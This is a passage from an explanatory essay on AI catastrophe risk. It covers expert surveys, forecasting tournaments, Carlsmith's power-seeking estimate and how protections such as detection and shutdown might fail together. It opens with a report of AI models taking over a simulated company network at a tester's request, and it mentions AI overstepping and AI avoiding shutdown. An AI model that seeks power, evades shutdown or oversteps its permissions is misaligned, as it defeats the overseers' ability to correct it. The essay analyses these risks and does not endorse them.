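The damage a model could do is easier to measure. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a well-defended imitation of a company's network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A typical run took GPT-6 Astra about 43 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra about 15. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error made the task easier than AISI had intended. AISI requested these attacks, so they were not misconduct. But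 if GPT-6.2 Astra oversteps as often as GPT-6 Astra does, it can do more before anyone notices.

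## How likely experts think catastrophe is

No AI system has caused a disaster that threatened humanity, so nobody can calculate the odds from past cases, as insurers do for house fires. Researchers have instead asked people for their estimates, or divided the catastrophe into steps and multiplied the probabilities of each step. The results range from well under 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, partly because people were estimating different things.

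### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer in 2023 was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. For the next round, published in September 2026, the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. The researchers answered that round in December 2024, so their answers don't reflect anything AI agents did in 2026.

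Opinion moved much less than the median's doubling from 5 to 10 per cent suggests. People like round numbers, so few answers lie between 5 and 10 per cent, and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. Across all versions of the question, 51 per cent of the researchers gave at least 10 per cent. If two in every hundred had answered 5 instead of 10, the median would have stayed below 10. The mean, which a minority of very worried researchers pulls up, rose by only about two percentage points.

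The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so a 56-year gap makes little sense, and AI Impacts can't fully explain it.

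The extinction questions seem more reliable. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the group used four versions in 2023, and the median answer was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. But all four ask about disaster, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to that framing. It also reports critics' complaint that speculation about extinction draws attention away from discrimination, lost privacy and other harms AI already causes.

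AI researchers seldom mention extinction unprompted. In a different survey of more than 4,000 of them, which Portfolio also describes, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent and still worry more, day to day, about fake videos. The AI Impacts respondents also disagreed about the pace of development. About a third were most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and another third if it developed more slowly.

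### Forecasters against specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict distant and unlikely events, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, so the institute rewarded participants partly for predicting what the others would say.

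The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent. Doubters pointed out, as RAND later did, that millions of people live in remote places. They added that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them.

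In 2023 the institute had 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants spend eight weeks reading and arguing, to find out why the two camps disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's from 25 to 20 per cent. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen next, and about how far to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. The sceptics said demonstrations would persuade them more, for example if an independent tester found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

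The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, just before the Hugging Face attack, it asked them about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, gives the panel's medians, which are in the last two rows of the table.

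| Who answered | Outcome | By | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than a tenth of people die | 2100 | 2.13% |
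| AI experts, 2022 | More than a tenth of people die | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | More than a tenth of people die | 2100 | 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2026 | More than a tenth of people die | 2100 | 5% |

The table can't show whether the apparent drop in concern between 2022 and 2026 means that any experts changed their minds, because the institute chose the later panel separately. The 12 per cent also comes from only 30 people.

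Most of these figures include the chance that very capable AI never arrives, whereas the question about the Singularity assumes that it does. After the tournament, some participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert on the 2026 panel put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow, but 10 per cent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

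### Ten per cent of what?

Individual researchers have given higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said after Coxon resigned in September 2026 that there was a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but its summary changes the period to "this decade", which leaves about four years instead of ten. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* includes his qualification that "the risk from present models is low".

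Hubinger is far more worried than the 2026 panel. The panel's median expert gave AI a 2 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger puts the chance of it killing everyone in less than half that time at more than 10 per cent.

International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within a decade did not seem unreasonable, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares human survival to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* takes Irving's and Nanda's estimates from interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that admits its sample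 is unrepresentative. Palisade approached people it already knew, many of them from safety teams, and most of those who agreed to an interview had something they wanted to say.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, warned that same month of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). News stories grouped his warning with Hubinger's, but losing control is a different outcome from extinction, and it would fail the power test even if everyone lived.

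Ten per cent thus means extinction within ten years when Hubinger uses it, and extinction or disempowerment at any time in the AI Impacts survey. The figure may also be popular partly because people who have read it in polls repeat it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models, when asked the AI Impacts question, answered about 10 per cent, which is between the median and the mean of the researchers' answers in 2023. The paper warns that the models are probably echoing their training data, including published polls.

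### Carlsmith's six steps

In a 2021 draft, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps, each assuming that the earlier ones had happened, which at least shows where the estimate comes from. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

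| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 0.65 | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 0.80 | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive | 0.40 | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, with very large effects, such as a trillion dollars of damage | 0.65 | 14% |
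| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 5.1% |

Carlsmith allows at step 3 that safe systems may be no harder to make than attractive ones. He gives step 5 a low probability because people might notice the damage at step 4 and stop it. At step 6 he leaves a small chance that humanity could lose power and still have a good long-term future, for instance if the machines turn out to have good values.

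He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Small changes to the factors could account for this increase, since raising each of the first five by a seventh roughly doubles the total. Few people could say whether a step like the third has a probability of 0.40 or 0.46.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

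- Scientific or technical barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- AI could become that powerful, but people ban the research.
- Powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy people.
- Some powerful AI would destroy people, but they reliably detect such systems and switch them off.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail. If each has a 0.9 chance of failing once those before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If each has a 0.5 chance, it is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. The result varies this much because all four factors change together. Someone who puts each chance at 0.6 gets about 13 per cent, twice the result at 0.5.

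This looks like a gloomier method than Carlsmith's, but the arithmetic is the same. His steps can be sorted, roughly, under the four protections:

| What fails | Carlsmith's steps | Carlsmith | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical barriers | 1 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| A ban | 2 | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| Harmless goals | 3 and 4 | 0.26 | 0.9 |
| Detection and shutdown | 5 and 6 | 0.38 | 0.9 |
| All four | | 5% | 66% |

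The pessimist's total is about 13 times Carlsmith's. The largest part of the difference comes from the third row, the dispute about what training produces inside a machine.

Estimates also depend on the period they cover. Carlsmith estimates the risk only up to 2070, but anyone relying on detection and shutdown needs them to work for as long as dangerous systems exist. If they had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, they would have a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in a century.

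#### When protections fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one takes the earlier failures into account, which is hard to do in one's head. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of four protections has a 0.9 chance of failing if it is hard and a 0.1 chance if it is easy. Asked about any one protection by itself, she would say 0.5, and multiplying four of those gives 6 per cent. The correct chance that all four fail is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, or about 33 per cent. The first failure is evidence that AI is hard to control, so she should expect the other protections to fail as well.

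Real protections probably depend on one another in this way. A government too weak to ban dangerous research might also be too weak to inspect it, and a company that couldn't give its systems the right goals might not be able to tell which had the wrong ones.

#### What the lists leave out

Multiplying more probabilities usually gives a smaller result. If someone split each of the four failures into two parts and gave every part a probability of 0.9, the result would drop from 66 to 43 per cent, even though the actual risk was the same. Each part should have a higher probability than the whole failure, but people tend to avoid numbers like 0.95 unless they feel very sure.

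Both lists also omit some possibilities. Carlsmith counts only AI that seeks power against its makers' intentions, so the risk of people using obedient AI to seize power or make a plague would add to his 5 per cent. The four ways to survive might need a fifth, since Goldstein and Salib argue that a machine with hostile goals could still gain more from trade than from war. If trade also had a 0.9 chance of failing to protect us, the 66 per cent would fall to 59.

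### Who answers, and how well they have forecast

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal to take its latest survey, and about 10 per cent replied. Of those who began the 2023 survey, 95 per cent reached the final questions, so few quit halfway, but that doesn't show what the nine in ten who never began the latest one think. Among those who replied, 51 per cent put the risk at 10 per cent or more. If the share among the others were half that, the share of everyone invited would be about 28 per cent. The survey could also understate concern. AI Impacts thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less, and some of them are very worried.

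Self-selection can greatly skew survey results. In an extreme case, audience members answered a version of the AI Impacts question before a public event at Harvard. Their mean answer was 50.5 per cent, three times that of the AI researchers. Some of the difference may be because the question was slightly different and was asked more than two years later, but the audience had also chosen to attend.

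There is more reason to trust superforecasters' calibration than specialists', though mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. Neither group has forecast AI well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both underestimated progress on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In the spring of 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

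The panel expects faster progress to bring more risk, so someone who accepts its reasoning but thinks it underestimates the speed of progress should move towards the higher estimates. But slow timelines no longer explain why superforecasters worry less than experts. In the same survey, the superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. They must think that capable AI is less likely to kill people, and their record of predicting benchmark results can't be used to judge whether they are right.

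In the 2022 tournament, the people who best predicted other participants' forecasts also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This may be a sign of good judgement, but it may also be because superforecasters are a small group who often talk to one another and know each other's views.

### People who live well under machine control

These questions don't distinguish the pet outcome, in which people fare well but machines can override them, from other outcomes. The FRI's thresholds count deaths, so a world of healthy, contented people without any say would not meet them. The 2023 collaboration defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an extremely deep and lasting collapse of the population or the economy. Machines could take over completely without meeting that definition if they sustained both the population and the economy.

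The closest survey questions each cover one test. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, but the question didn't cover how people would fare afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the 2026 panel's forecasts of how people would fare. With rapid progress, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100, while most groups expected people around the world to be barely more satisfied with their lives in 2040 than now. The panel's questions about power covered only human rulers. The median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that rapid progress would leave two more of the largest democracies authoritarian by 2040.

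So a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe does not imply a 90 per cent chance of a benign shift in power. Two invented researchers, Vera and Tomáš, could give AI Impacts the same answer while expecting very different futures:

| Outcome | Vera | Tomáš |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or people lose control and fare badly | 10% | 10% |
| Superintelligence never arrives | 20% | 20% |
| People fare well, but machines can override them | 60% | 10% |
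| People fare well, and nothing can override them | 10% | 60% |

Even Vera and Tomáš's agreement depends on how they read the question. If they both counted comfortable people with no say as having suffered a "permanent and severe disempowerment", Vera would answer 70 per cent and Tomáš 20.
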